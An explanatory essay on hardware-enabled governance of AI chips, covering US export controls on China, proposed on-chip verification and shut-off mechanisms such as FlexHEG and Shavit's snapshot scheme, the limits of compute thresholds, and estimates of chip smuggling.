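# Hardware-enabled governance of AI chips: AI safety or geopolitical control?

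## AI chips, export controls and the mechanisms proposed for them

Hardware-enabled governance of AI chips means building features into the processors that train and run AI models, or into the software that manages those processors, so that outsiders can learn how and where the owners use them, or limit that use. An AI chip here is a processor for the heavy arithmetic of AI, and data centres run them by the thousand. The term does not cover the chips in phones and laptops. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, cite an estimate that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced as of 2023.

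People want such features for two different reasons. Some worry that AI systems could escape their makers' control or help someone build a weapon, and want governments to be able to check that nobody is training a model beyond an agreed limit. Others want to keep advanced American chips out of China. The same document often gives both reasons. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists both catching chip smugglers and verifying future international agreements as benefits. Critics suspect that safety is mostly a respectable justification for restricting China.

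### Why chips

The standard case for governing AI through its hardware comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Making an AI model takes data, algorithms, skilled people and compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running the model. The case for governing compute rests largely on the difficulty of governing the other three. Anyone can easily copy data and algorithms, and nobody can recall them after publication. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Skilled people are hard to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit how far a state may control them.

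Chips are physical objects, which makes them easier to govern in several ways. Large clusters of them are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking and cooling, and sits in a building that may cover several football fields. Chips are also excludable, since whoever holds a chip can disconnect everyone else from it, and two users cannot use the same processing time. Finally, inspectors can count chips, and the speed of each model is a known specification.

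Very few firms make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of the leading ones, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and which only the Dutch firm ASML builds. According to figures that Sastry and colleagues collected, Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, and TSMC did about 90 per cent of contract manufacturing at the most advanced sizes in 2020, with Samsung doing the rest. These figures are several years old and may well have changed, but the basic arrangement persists. TSMC makes Nvidia's H200, the chip at the centre of the current trade dispute between Washington and Beijing, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that the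 window in which so few manufacturers could put a governance feature into nearly every advanced chip is narrowing, and that the more ambitious features need between 18 months and four years of development, then about four more years to spread.

Sastry and colleagues concede that an owner might hide a data centre underground or within another industrial site, and that even a visible one gives no outward sign of which models it hosts. These limits explain the interest in features on the chips themselves.

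The standard case for compute governance has another limit: it leaves open who should control compute, and whether for safety or geopolitical advantage. A regulator can use excludability to stop a reckless company at home, and a government can use it to hold back a foreign rival. Sastry and colleagues include both uses, since they count the power to influence who builds which AI systems, and when, among the benefits of compute. The United States had already restricted chip sales to China when they wrote in February 2024, and they mention such controls as one way governments were using compute to govern AI.

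### Training runs and how to count them

A neural network acquires its abilities in a training run, when software feeds it large quantities of data and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, so that its predictions improve. For a frontier developer, meaning a company that works at or near the limit of current capability, this can take more than 100,000 chips at once. Sastry and colleagues suggest that one copy of the finished model may need only a few dozen chips, and a thief can take the weights as a file. They want oversight of training as well as of use mainly because developers would find it hardest to hide during training.

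Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that neural networks perform in vast numbers. The estimated size of a run is the number of chips, times the operations each can do per second, times the share of that speed they reach in practice, times the running time in seconds. For example, 20,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40 per cent of that speed, together do 8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, or about 6 × 10²⁵ in 90 days.

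Some AI rules use such totals as thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which the imaginary run above would pass in about two weeks. An American executive order of October 2023 required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, which the same cluster would reach in about 145 days. A later order revoked it in January 2025. As Ansari notes, both rules relied on developers' self-reported figures, and neither provided an independent technical way to check them.

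The reason for regulating a count of operations is what researchers call scaling laws. As developers increase compute, data and model size together, the model's error on its training task (for a language model, predicting the next word) falls along a smooth curve, a power law. Performance on a particular practical task is less predictable, but the relationship has held well enough for developers to invest heavily in compute. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute behind notable AI systems doubled roughly every six months after 2010 and grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years, much faster than chips improved. Most of the difference came from spending on more chips. The main weakness of compute as a proxy for capability is that a model can become more capable without a larger training run, through better algorithms, learning from a bigger model's outputs, or using more computation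 when it runs.

### The export controls

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, imposed licence requirements on sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Nvidia then designed chips that fell just below the limits, and in October 2023 BIS redrew the limits to cover them. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went much further. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), it exempted 18 partner countries from licensing, capped the computing power that most others could buy, and set a presumption of refusal for China, Russia and North Korea. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, though the law firm O'Melveny noted that the 2022 and 2023 restrictions remained in place. In January 2026 BIS began to consider licences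 for H200 sales to China case by case. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped shipping. It gave no reason, but Beijing had restricted H200 imports. Since 19 November 2026, a new BIS rule has also required exporters to get a licence for chips bound for any data centre in the world that they know will supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The same rule formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

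American officials have been fairly open about what the controls are for. In September 2022, weeks before the first of them, the national security adviser Jake Sullivan said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as semiconductors, as quoted in The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). The underlying statute lets the president restrict exports that could contribute significantly to another country's military potential. BIS (2026) presented the November rule as a way to stop buyers from evading the existing restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. The government has also sought revenue from chip sales. It agreed in August 2025 to take 15 per cent of the proceeds from sales of a weaker Nvidia chip, the H20, and it collects a 25 per cent tariff on H200s that pass through the United States for testing on their way to China.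 The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) finds the tariff's legality debatable, because the export-control statute forbids fees in connection with licences.

These rules regulate the sale of chips and do not depend on any special feature in the hardware. CNAS observed in 2024 that exporters and officials had no reliable way to know who held a chip after export or what the holder did with it. A safety regulator looking at a data centre from outside has the same problem. BIS seems to have noticed this overlap, since its 2023 update invited proposals to exempt chips with hardware that could limit the training of large models "with capabilities of concern".

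### The mechanisms

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature in a chip, its firmware or its attached hardware that reports on or restricts the chip's use. Some versions would need new chips, but O'Gara and colleagues note that others might need only a software update that uses security functions already in the chip. A familiar example from consumer electronics is the iPhone's security module, which blocks unauthorised applications. A bad precedent is the US National Security Agency's Clipper chip, which contained a back door through which officials could read private data.

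Most of the proposals rely on attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by a chip about its identity, software or state. The chip signs with a secret key that its owner cannot read, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the statement came from that chip and that nobody altered it.

Location verification checks whether a chip is in or near the place its owner declares. A server at a known site sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. This gives only a maximum distance from the server, but with servers in the right places, that can be enough to show that a chip is not in China.

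Workload verification checks what a group of chips has computed, such as how large a training run was or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. It requires much more than a location check, because an owner could report honestly on some chips and omit the rest.

An operating licence is a renewable digital key without which a chip stops working or slows down. Engineers often call this offline licensing, and it is different from the export licence a government grants to a seller. In the version O'Gara and colleagues describe, each key allows a fixed amount of computation, which a meter on the chip counts down. Each key also carries an identity number and a serial number so that the owner cannot copy it to another chip or use it twice.

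Remote shut-off lets someone at a distance disable a chip or reduce its performance. In most designs, they do this by declining to renew the chip's operating licence rather than by sending a command, so whoever issues the licence keys can also shut off the chip.

FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, would combine several of these parts in one open, updatable device. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, focuses on the location of chips.

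The most useful line to draw through the list separates verification from enforcement. With verification, other people learn what happened. With enforcement, the chip stops working, or slows down, when someone tries to use it in a forbidden way. Attestation, location checks and workload checks belong to verification; operating licences and remote shut-off belong to enforcement. (Ansari, who sorts 20 mechanisms, splits the first group further into monitoring and verification proper.)

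The difference is political as much as technical. If a location check finds a chip in the wrong country, somebody still has to decide whether to act. With an operating licence, the issuer of the keys makes that decision in advance and for every chip at once. Ansari therefore judges the main obstacle to remote disablement to be political, because many states will not accept that a single foreign authority can turn off their data centres. If the firmware permits it, an update after a chip has left the factory could also tie a location check to a shut-off, turning a feature that only reported into one that also restricts.

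### What "serves" can mean

The question of whether such features serve AI safety or geopolitical control is ambiguous, because "serve" can refer to what the designers intend, what the law requires, or what the features can do.

Location verification looks more or less like a safety measure depending on whether one considers its designers' aims, the law or what the feature can do. Its designers may well have safety in mind. O'Gara and colleagues, some of whom work at organisations that campaign on AI risk, hope it could one day support international agreements that reserve advanced chips for those who develop AI responsibly, though they also recommend it for enforcing export controls. The law has so far served other purposes. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) requires exporters of H200s to show that the sale will not shrink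 the supply available to American customers, that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chip's performance and security. None of these conditions concerns the size or safety of the models the buyer goes on to train. A location check establishes roughly where a chip is, but it cannot distinguish a dangerous training run from harmless work such as weather forecasting.

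The same circuit for an operating licence could be used to hold every signatory of a treaty to a common limit on training, or to enforce one country's embargo. Its use depends on who issues the keys and on what terms, not on the circuit's design or the engineer's intentions.

The question is therefore whether a hardware feature and the rules around it help to prevent dangerous AI development by anyone, including developers in the country that writes the rules, or only help that country to withhold chips from another. Withholding chips from a rival could itself reduce the danger, so the two aims could coincide, but that would need a separate argument because nothing in the hardware guarantees it.

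## The safety case: checking limits on training and agreements to pause

People who want hardware-enabled mechanisms for safety reasons usually start from distrust between rivals. Suppose two governments both fear that the next, much larger training run could produce a system nobody can control. Each would prefer that neither went ahead. But a government that stops alone gives up an economic and military lead, and may not make anybody safer, because its rival can still build the system. So each will accept a limit only if it can check that the other keeps to it. Companies that fear losing to a competitor are in much the same position.

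Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, find this fear in both Washington and Beijing. Lobbyists have told the US Congress that strict safety rules would hand the American lead to China. The Chinese government backed away from its own stricter proposals amid talk that failing to develop was the greatest threat to security.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) reports a simple game-theoretic model in which an agreement is stable if quick detection keeps a cheat's chance of winning the race to 75 per cent or less, governments put the risk of catastrophe in an uncoordinated race at 10 per cent or more, and they value winning at no more than about one and a half times the existing balance of power. Rough arithmetic shows why numbers like these come out near break-even. If the existing balance is worth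 1, victory 1.5, and defeat or catastrophe 0, cheating is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, so a government gains almost nothing by it. But if a government puts the risk at 2 per cent and the value of victory at 3, cheating is worth about 2.2, and it will cheat. Verification can lower a cheat's chance of winning, but it cannot convince governments that the danger is real.

An inspector could in principle sit in the data centre and read the code, but neither side will want that, because code and weights are what a rival would most like to copy. Petrie and colleagues also worry that open inspection would speed up the race by spreading the technology. They doubt that the major powers would ever trust a neutral body to inspect everything and report only whether the parties had complied, so they want hardware to do that job.

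Outside observers can learn little about what a data centre is computing. A power meter shows that it is busy but, as Ansari points out, cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. Nobody has published a false-alarm rate for this method. Under cooperative conditions, software that sorts workloads by power use, network traffic and similar signals has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who tries to disguise the work.

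### Snapshots, records and recomputation

Later proposals repeatedly draw on a scheme from Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, whose title refers to a language model from Google's DeepMind. Shavit asks how a government could be confident that nobody has used large numbers of AI chips for a training run that breaks agreed rules. The scheme needs special firmware on the chips, a record kept by the developer, and a directory of who owns which chips.

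While a chip trains a model, its memory holds some of the model's weights. The firmware occasionally computes a hash of them, a short fingerprint of the data, at a moment the owner cannot predict. Anyone with the same data gets the same hash, but nobody can work back from the hash to the data. The chip signs the hash and stores it where the owner cannot alter it. An inspector can collect it later without seeing the weights.

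Meanwhile, the developer keeps a record of the training run that includes the data, the code and settings, and full copies of the weights saved at intervals. The verifier, who may work for a domestic regulator or for another state, reads the hashes from a random sample of chips. The developer has to show which run produced each hash, and at what point in the run. The verifier can then work out the size of the run from the record.

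A developer could invent the record, so the verifier checks a few stretches of it. For each one, the verifier starts from the weights saved at the beginning, runs the stated code on the stated data, and checks that the result matches the weights saved at the end. Recomputing everything would take as much computation as the original run, but a small sample is enough to make lying risky if the developer cannot guess which stretches the verifier will pick. This step exposes the developer's secrets, so Baker and colleagues want it done on small clusters that both parties have physically secured and that release only the verdict.

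A cheat should find it very hard to invent an innocent training record that matches the real hashes, because the weights at any moment depend on every earlier step of training, and a different run would have to pass through exactly the same weights. No one can yet be sure of this. Shavit treats it as a new variant of a known research problem, proof of learning, and two years later Baker and colleagues still listed tests for data and code designed to fool such checks among the open challenges. Rounding can also make the same calculation come out slightly differently on two machines, so the verifier has to tolerate small mismatches, and a cheat may be able to hide something within that tolerance.

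The scheme fails if the developer trains on chips the verifier doesn't know about, so Shavit wants to monitor the supply chain to prevent anyone from building up a large stock of untracked chips. The scheme covers only specialised AI chips, not consumer devices.

### What a verifier would see in a 29-day run

A cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second and running at 40 per cent of that speed, performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. It would pass the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ total operations on the third day. It would take about 29 days to reach 10²⁶, the level at which the revoked American order required a report.

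The verifier would know about the building long before the run began. If the chips resemble Nvidia's H100, they draw about 125 megawatts before cooling. From the first day, the electricity meter would show a high, steady load, which is consistent with a training run but also with several innocent uses.

The logs on the chips are more informative. Shavit's illustrative rate is 0.1 snapshots per chip per day, or one every ten days on average. At that rate the cluster logs about 10,000 hashes a day and 290,000 over the run. If the snapshots are taken at random times, the chance that a given chip has logged at least one is roughly 10 per cent after one day, 63 per cent after ten days and 94 per cent after 29.

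The most attractive feature of the scheme is how little inspection it needs. Suppose the owner has a million chips, all in the directory, and secretly uses 100,000 of them for this run. An inspector who comes on day 29 and reads the logs of 31 chips, picked at random from the million, has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one hash that the owner cannot explain. Using fewer chips for longer does not help the owner much. With 10,000 chips the run takes 289 days, and the inspector has to read about 300 logs for the same chance.

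The timing is less comfortable. The hashes sit on the chips until somebody collects them. If inspectors come every 30 days and the owner starts on the morning after a visit, the run is over before they return. They will discover it, but by then the model exists and its owner can copy the weights to a disk. To catch the run on day 15, when it has done about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, inspectors have to come every fortnight or collect the hashes over a network. (They would need to read 37 logs by then, because fewer chips have logged anything.)

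If an honest developer declares the run and stops just short of 10²⁶, the hashes match the record. If the verifier chooses to recompute a thousandth of the run, a secured cluster of 1,000 similar chips can do it in about three days. Shavit's scheme produces evidence and leaves the response to governments.

### FlexHEG

Petrie and colleagues want a device that can check compliance on the spot and, if the parties wish, stop a forbidden run automatically. Their reports on FlexHEG, commissioned by the British research funding agency ARIA, describe two main parts: a secure enclosure around the AI chip and its memory, and a small "guarantee processor" next to the chip, inside the enclosure, that can observe the data and instructions going in and out.

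*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how to build the enclosure around an AI chip. If the aim is only to verify what happened, the enclosure can be tamper-evident, meaning that a break-in leaves a mark for an inspector to find, as with the seals that nuclear inspectors use. If the aim is to guarantee what the chip will do in future, the enclosure has to respond to the break-in itself. A fine conductive mesh in the walls changes its electrical properties when somebody drills through it, and the device then wipes its secret keys. It can also destroy the AI chip, for instance by discharging a capacitor into it or, more experimentally, by igniting nanothermite on its surface. Cooling is difficult because a modern AI chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and the air or liquid that carries it away has to pass through the wall without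 giving an attacker a way in.

The guarantee processor is separate from the AI chip because Nvidia keeps its chip designs secret, so neither China nor anyone else could check them for back doors. A small, simple processor can have an open design, which auditors could compare with scans of randomly chosen units. Petrie and Aarne prefer to put the processor on the only path by which data reach the AI chip, so that nothing can bypass it. They think a promising place to start is the network card, which already handles traffic between servers and can be replaced with one from another manufacturer. The processor would have to encrypt the traffic it handles. They estimate this would take about 3 per cent of a chip's computing power for the fast links between neighbouring chips, and a further 11 per cent if the processor also encrypted all traffic to memory. They guess developers would accept 1 or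 2 per cent of extra cost in ordinary circumstances, and 5 per cent if regulations demanded it.

Guarantee processors count the operations in a run by attaching a signed receipt to every intermediate result they pass on. If devices A, B and C contributed X, Y and Z operations to a result, the next receipt can record the total as X + Y + Z, and a later one can show only that the total was below some limit. In the 29-day example, a developer using 100,000 chips would either produce a single statement that the model took less than 10²⁶ operations or fail to produce one. The verifier learns nothing about the architecture or the data. Petrie and colleagues admit that this account skips some open problems. For instance, a developer could evade the count by feeding the model "training data" that another system had used a great deal of computation to produce.

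A developer may also want to prove that it has trained no forbidden model at all. To do this, it produces receipts for everything its chips have done and shows that they add up to the capacity of the data centre. Baker and colleagues also rely on such compute accounting. The accounting is difficult because chips never reach their nominal speed. In 29 days the example cluster could nominally have done 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations, so a developer who declares 10²⁶ leaves 60 per cent of the capacity unexplained. Its software may be unable to achieve more than 40 per cent, or it may have used some of the remaining capacity to train a second model. To tell which, the verifier needs a good independent estimate of the achievable speed, and Baker and colleagues count such estimates among the unsolved research problems.

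The device is "flexible" because its rules are set in software. An update takes effect only if enough of the parties named in advance have signed it. Those parties could be the owner alone or a group of states, and who they should be is a political question. The processor could block the chip from running unless an update arrives about every three months. Three 29-day runs fit into that time, so governments that wanted to stop training at short notice would need a much shorter interval, which the design allows.

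Enforcement is optional. With verification only, the example run goes past its limit on day 29, the developer cannot produce the required receipt, and other states decide what to do. With enforcement, the chips stop on day 29. Petrie and colleagues concede that a worldwide regime of this kind has significant potential for abuse. They argue that devices set up only to verify would give states no coercive power they lack today.

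Their proposal is less ambitious than an earlier one by David Dalrymple, one of the four authors. He imagined a device that would enforce agreed rules by itself, so that no authority would need to know where any chip was or who owned it. The joint report drops this idea as probably infeasible for early versions. A chip cannot detect malicious intent, and nobody can yet define the safety of an advanced model precisely enough for a device to test it. Nor should anyone trust an untried enclosure without occasional inspections, which require a registry of owners and locations.

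The enclosure may be the weakest part. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably break the best ones available now, though they find it hard to say what each break would cost. That cost matters a great deal because a state that wanted to run the example in secret would have to open 100,000 single-chip enclosures, or fewer if each held several chips, and leave no trace on any that an inspector might examine. Ansari argues that governance hardware should be judged by whether tampering is detectable, even if it is not impossible, which is roughly the standard for nuclear inspections.

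### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues rely less on any single device. After a literature review and 18 interviews with experts, they describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance alone. They consider only large-scale activity, meaning thousands of chips over several months.

One layer uses security features inside the AI chips, which would log traces of their work for confidential analysis. It offers the closest view of what a chip does, but each state has to trust a supplier that may be foreign and hostile. Another layer uses network taps, which are devices vetted by both sides that intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work. FlexHEG is counted as part of this layer. A further layer combines analogue sensors, such as power meters, with recomputation of declared work on secured machines. Taps and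 sensors could be attached to existing chips, including those with poor built-in security.

The remaining three layers are protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies, none of which depends on chips. A training run on 100,000 chips needs engineers, technicians and managers, any of whom might reveal it. These methods have precedents and need little preparation. How well they would work is uncertain, because it depends on how many people know about a secret run, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

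According to the report, states could get some assurance fairly soon from the three layers based on people, which need no governance hardware. The layers based on chips, taps and sensors will probably remain open to circumvention until there has been substantial research, testing and construction. A government that wanted a verified limit today would therefore have to rely mainly on human sources. This does not refute the case for hardware, which rests on the hope of firmer assurance later.

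Since then, research has mostly focused on methods outside the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes to hash and time-stamp all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. The operator would later have to show that its declared workloads account for that traffic. The verifier would not have to attach anything to individual chips, but the method cannot reveal an undeclared data centre. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) concerns the electric current that chips draw, and cites a set of recordings from Nvidia's H200 in which training is hidden inside work declared as serving users. Such data are welcome because researchers have done little testing against deliberate disguise.

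### How soon

The most ambitious use of these mechanisms is a pause. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button", a set of measures that would make training above an agreed ceiling impossible or at least very difficult. Some of the group are campaigners, but they set out what a pause would require without assuming that the political will for one already exists. They mention 10²⁵ operations as a possible initial ceiling. The example cluster would reach that on its third day, far too soon for a monthly inspection to help, so it makes sense that they want limits that act automatically.

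Their plan combines features on the chips with tracking and law. A global registry would record how many advanced chips each factory made and where they went. Cloud companies would check the identity of large customers. States would set production quotas and export controls, with an international body modelled on those for nuclear and chemical weapons. Export controls are part of this safety plan, but a multilateral council would set their terms.

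Al Ramiah and colleagues collect earlier studies' time estimates for the on-chip features. Petrie and Aarne estimate that FlexHEG hardware built directly into new chips would take one to four years to add to all the leading designs, and that it would take a further 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop mattering at the frontier.

| Mechanism | Estimated time | Main weakness | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
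| Limits on how many chips can work together over a network | Less than a year | Developers can train across separate clusters | Al Ramiah and colleagues |
| Operating licences in firmware | Within a year | Low resistance to tampering | Al Ramiah and colleagues |
| Model locking, in which chips encrypt a model's weights so that only approved chips can run it | 1 to 5 years | The original developer can still misuse the model | Al Ramiah and colleagues |
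| FlexHEG, including tamper-proof limits on total operations | Several years | Needs new or added hardware | Al Ramiah and colleagues |
| FlexHEG built into chips, until it displaces older chips at the frontier | 3.7 to 7.9 years after work begins | Needs the manufacturers' help | Petrie and Aarne |

The measures that can be introduced quickly are weak. Ansari similarly finds, across 20 mechanisms, that those a treaty most needs, such as tamper-resistant counting of operations on the chip, are the least mature. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia built the counters for debugging, and software can access them too easily for a treaty to rely on them.

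In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the big data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. But by their own figures, a manufacturer that started work on built-in hardware in December 2026 would finish the transition between the middle of 2030 and late 2034. Adding devices to existing chips would be faster. It may also be the only way to include countries that export controls stop from buying the newest American chips, since a treaty has to cover the chips those countries actually use.

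Petrie and colleagues expected export controls, together with companies' wish to protect their models from theft, to create the first market for this technology. In their scenario, the US government requires secure, verifiable chips in certain data centres abroad, engineers fix the flaws, and the great powers adopt the system only later, for an agreement among themselves. They had in mind the AI Diffusion Rule, which has since been dropped. Nothing in the scenario guarantees the last step, because a government that had paid for the technology to control others might see no reason to submit to it.

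### Chips that nobody has declared

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) favour an agreement, but their survey, *How to Catch a GPU*, is the most sceptical of the surveys on this point. Both work at the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for an agreement, and Koopmanschap also worked on the pause-button proposal. They divide the task into preventing violations on monitored chips, preventing newly made chips from reaching unmonitored users, and finding chips that are already hidden. They then ask how well each part would work as the compute needed for a violation falls.

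Koopmanschap and Barten are fairly confident about monitored chips. Inspectors, cameras, power measurements, features on the chips and recomputation would all help, and if doubts remained, the inspectors could cut the power and check that it stayed off. This crude kind of pause needs no special feature on the chip. Cleverer mechanisms could let harmless work continue, which would make an agreement less disruptive and so easier to accept. Koopmanschap and Barten are also fairly confident about new chips, because so few companies can make them. Only three firms produce the necessary memory, for example, and in the worst case governments could halt production.

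Hidden chips are the problem. Epoch AI, a research institute, has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest but would still leave about a million unaccounted for. A tenth of that million would be enough for the 29-day run.

Large data centres are easy to find in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an automatic classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample, which corresponds to roughly 10,000 H100s, and missed all four below that size. Large sites have rows of cooling towers, but a site with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment like that on a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits into a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if the owners actively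 hide them, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

They measure feasibility by facility size rather than in years, and they leave out the politics, including how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

### Does a compute limit still limit anything?

Critics of compute limits can point to algorithms that need less computation, models that do more of their computation when in use, and training spread over many sites. Supporters know about all three developments, but they answer some better than others.

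If better algorithms let a developer achieve with 10²⁵ operations what used to take 10²⁶, a limit of 10²⁶ no longer prevents what it was meant to prevent. Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that regulators should therefore lower the limit as algorithms improve. An expert panel would monitor a broad set of capability tests and lower the limit when a model reached a given score with less compute than before. Because the tests are imprecise, the panel would leave a wide safety margin. FlexHEG would suit this approach well because its rules can be updated.

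That deals with the rule, but inspectors would still have to find the buildings, which can shrink as algorithms improve. A run of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days takes 100,000 of the example's chips, a run of 10²⁵ takes 10,000, and a run of 10²⁴ takes 1,000. Each tenfold improvement in algorithms lets a dangerous run fit in a site a tenth of the size. After two such improvements, a run that needed a site easy to spot by satellite fits in one that looks like a supermarket. One of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten review would already ban runs above 10²⁴. Their best reply is that the hidden stock need not grow. If every new chip goes into a monitored site, inspectors have to search only for chips that existed when the agreement began. This is a fair point, and a reason to start tracking early. But better algorithms make the old chips more useful every year, so they remain a risk even when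 newer chips are faster. Compute limits can delay dangerous runs, but nobody in this literature knows for how long.

Another difficulty is that a limit on training does not count the computation used to run models. Developers now improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and then trains on the results. Producing those attempts looks much like serving customers, so a developer could tell inspectors that it was only running an existing model while it was collecting data to train the next one.

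Supporters reply that a verifier should account for all the work a data centre does, not only training. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, lists some severe measures for doing this. Chips could have to prove that more than 95 per cent of their computation went on declared work. Inspectors could wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, so that new weights never survived for long. Or they could check outputs by recomputing them, strictly enough that almost no hidden data could leave the building. The post's author thinks that any one of these would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms, and guesses that developers would need at least a year to find a way around it, unless AI systems greatly sped up the research. That is a large exception, because rapid research by AI systems is one of the things that might lead governments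 to seek an agreement.

The reply is weaker for models that already exist. Petrie and colleagues suggest that FlexHEG devices could block the release of a model to any chip outside the system, which would keep its later use under the same rules. This works only for models trained on such devices. Running a copy that is already outside the system may take only a few dozen chips, and none of the schemes described here covers activity on that scale.

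Limits on networking would be the quickest measure to introduce, but training across many sites weakens them more than it weakens any other measure. They assume that a big run needs a big, tightly connected cluster. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite DeepMind research that achieved comparable results with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips, and they accept that such limits may soon lose most of their value. They recommend combining the limits with methods that count total operations. Counting still works when training is spread across sites, because a FlexHEG receipt travels with each intermediate result from one building to the next.

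The hardware check still works when training is scattered across many sites, but only on chips that have the device. Scattering makes undeclared chips much harder to find. A hundred hidden sites with 1,000 chips each could complete the 29-day run if their owner could coordinate them without losing much speed, and satellites would probably miss every site. The number of people involved might expose them, since the owner would have to buy, install and maintain equipment at a hundred addresses and keep all the staff quiet. The verifier would therefore again be relying on informants and spies.

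## The national-security case: keeping advanced chips out of rival hands

Keeping advanced chips out of China is a narrower problem than inspecting for treaty compliance. It requires finding out whether American chips have reached prohibited buyers, not what every data centre is computing. It also requires no agreement with Beijing.

Supporters argue that AI is useful to armies and intelligence services, and that Washington can hold its rivals back by blocking sales of the best AI chips, which American firms design. It has tried to do this since 2022, but large-scale smuggling has undermined the effort, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is too small to track each chip after export. If chips could report their own location, the agency could send its few investigators to cases that look suspicious.

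Supporters often take the military value of AI for granted. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) calls the chips strategic assets and names bioweapons development and military intelligence among the uses that controls should prevent. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of an organisation best known for warning that AI could cause human extinction, reports that Nvidia's chips have turned up in Chinese military systems. It also quotes Nvidia's reply that selling commercial chips threatens national security no more than selling airliners or pickup trucks.

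Nvidia's comparison is more convincing for a few chips than for a hundred thousand. An army can probably get a few despite the rules, and Avellar and Grunewald concede that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not need exceptional amounts of compute. The case for controls is therefore strongest for training frontier models and running them on a large scale, which take many chips.

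Even a sceptic can accept part of the argument for enforcing the controls, since they already exist. If smugglers ignore them, honest exporters still lose sales, but the controls keep few chips out of China.

### How many chips get through

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Together, those chips have as much compute as one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. If each chip were as fast as those in the 29-day training run described earlier, they would be enough for four such runs at once.

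The number of smuggled chips is very uncertain. Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, explained to Tavenner how researchers estimate it. Indictments and press investigations have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, and the chips in those schemes give a minimum. Epoch AI and CNAS have built statistical models of the whole trade, including the undetected part. Feldgoise says it matters a great deal whether that part is 50 per cent or 90 per cent of the total. The total would be twice the known amount at 50 per cent and ten times the known amount at 90 per cent, so the same evidence can support estimates that differ by a factor of five. An estimate much more precise than "hundreds of thousands" is therefore not justified.

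The way Nvidia sells its chips makes smuggling easier. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and any of them can divert it to a place or user that its export licence did not allow. There are few large distributors but many small resellers. Nvidia and the server makers are liable for what a reseller does only if they know that it plans to divert the chips, although they must look into warning signs and may not deliberately avoid finding out. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the investigative non-profit C4ADS, uses Chinese government records, trade data and company records to trace the likely routes. They include purchases by universities, shipments through Southeast Asia, and an importer of $4.6 billion worth of chips that American authorities were already scrutinising.

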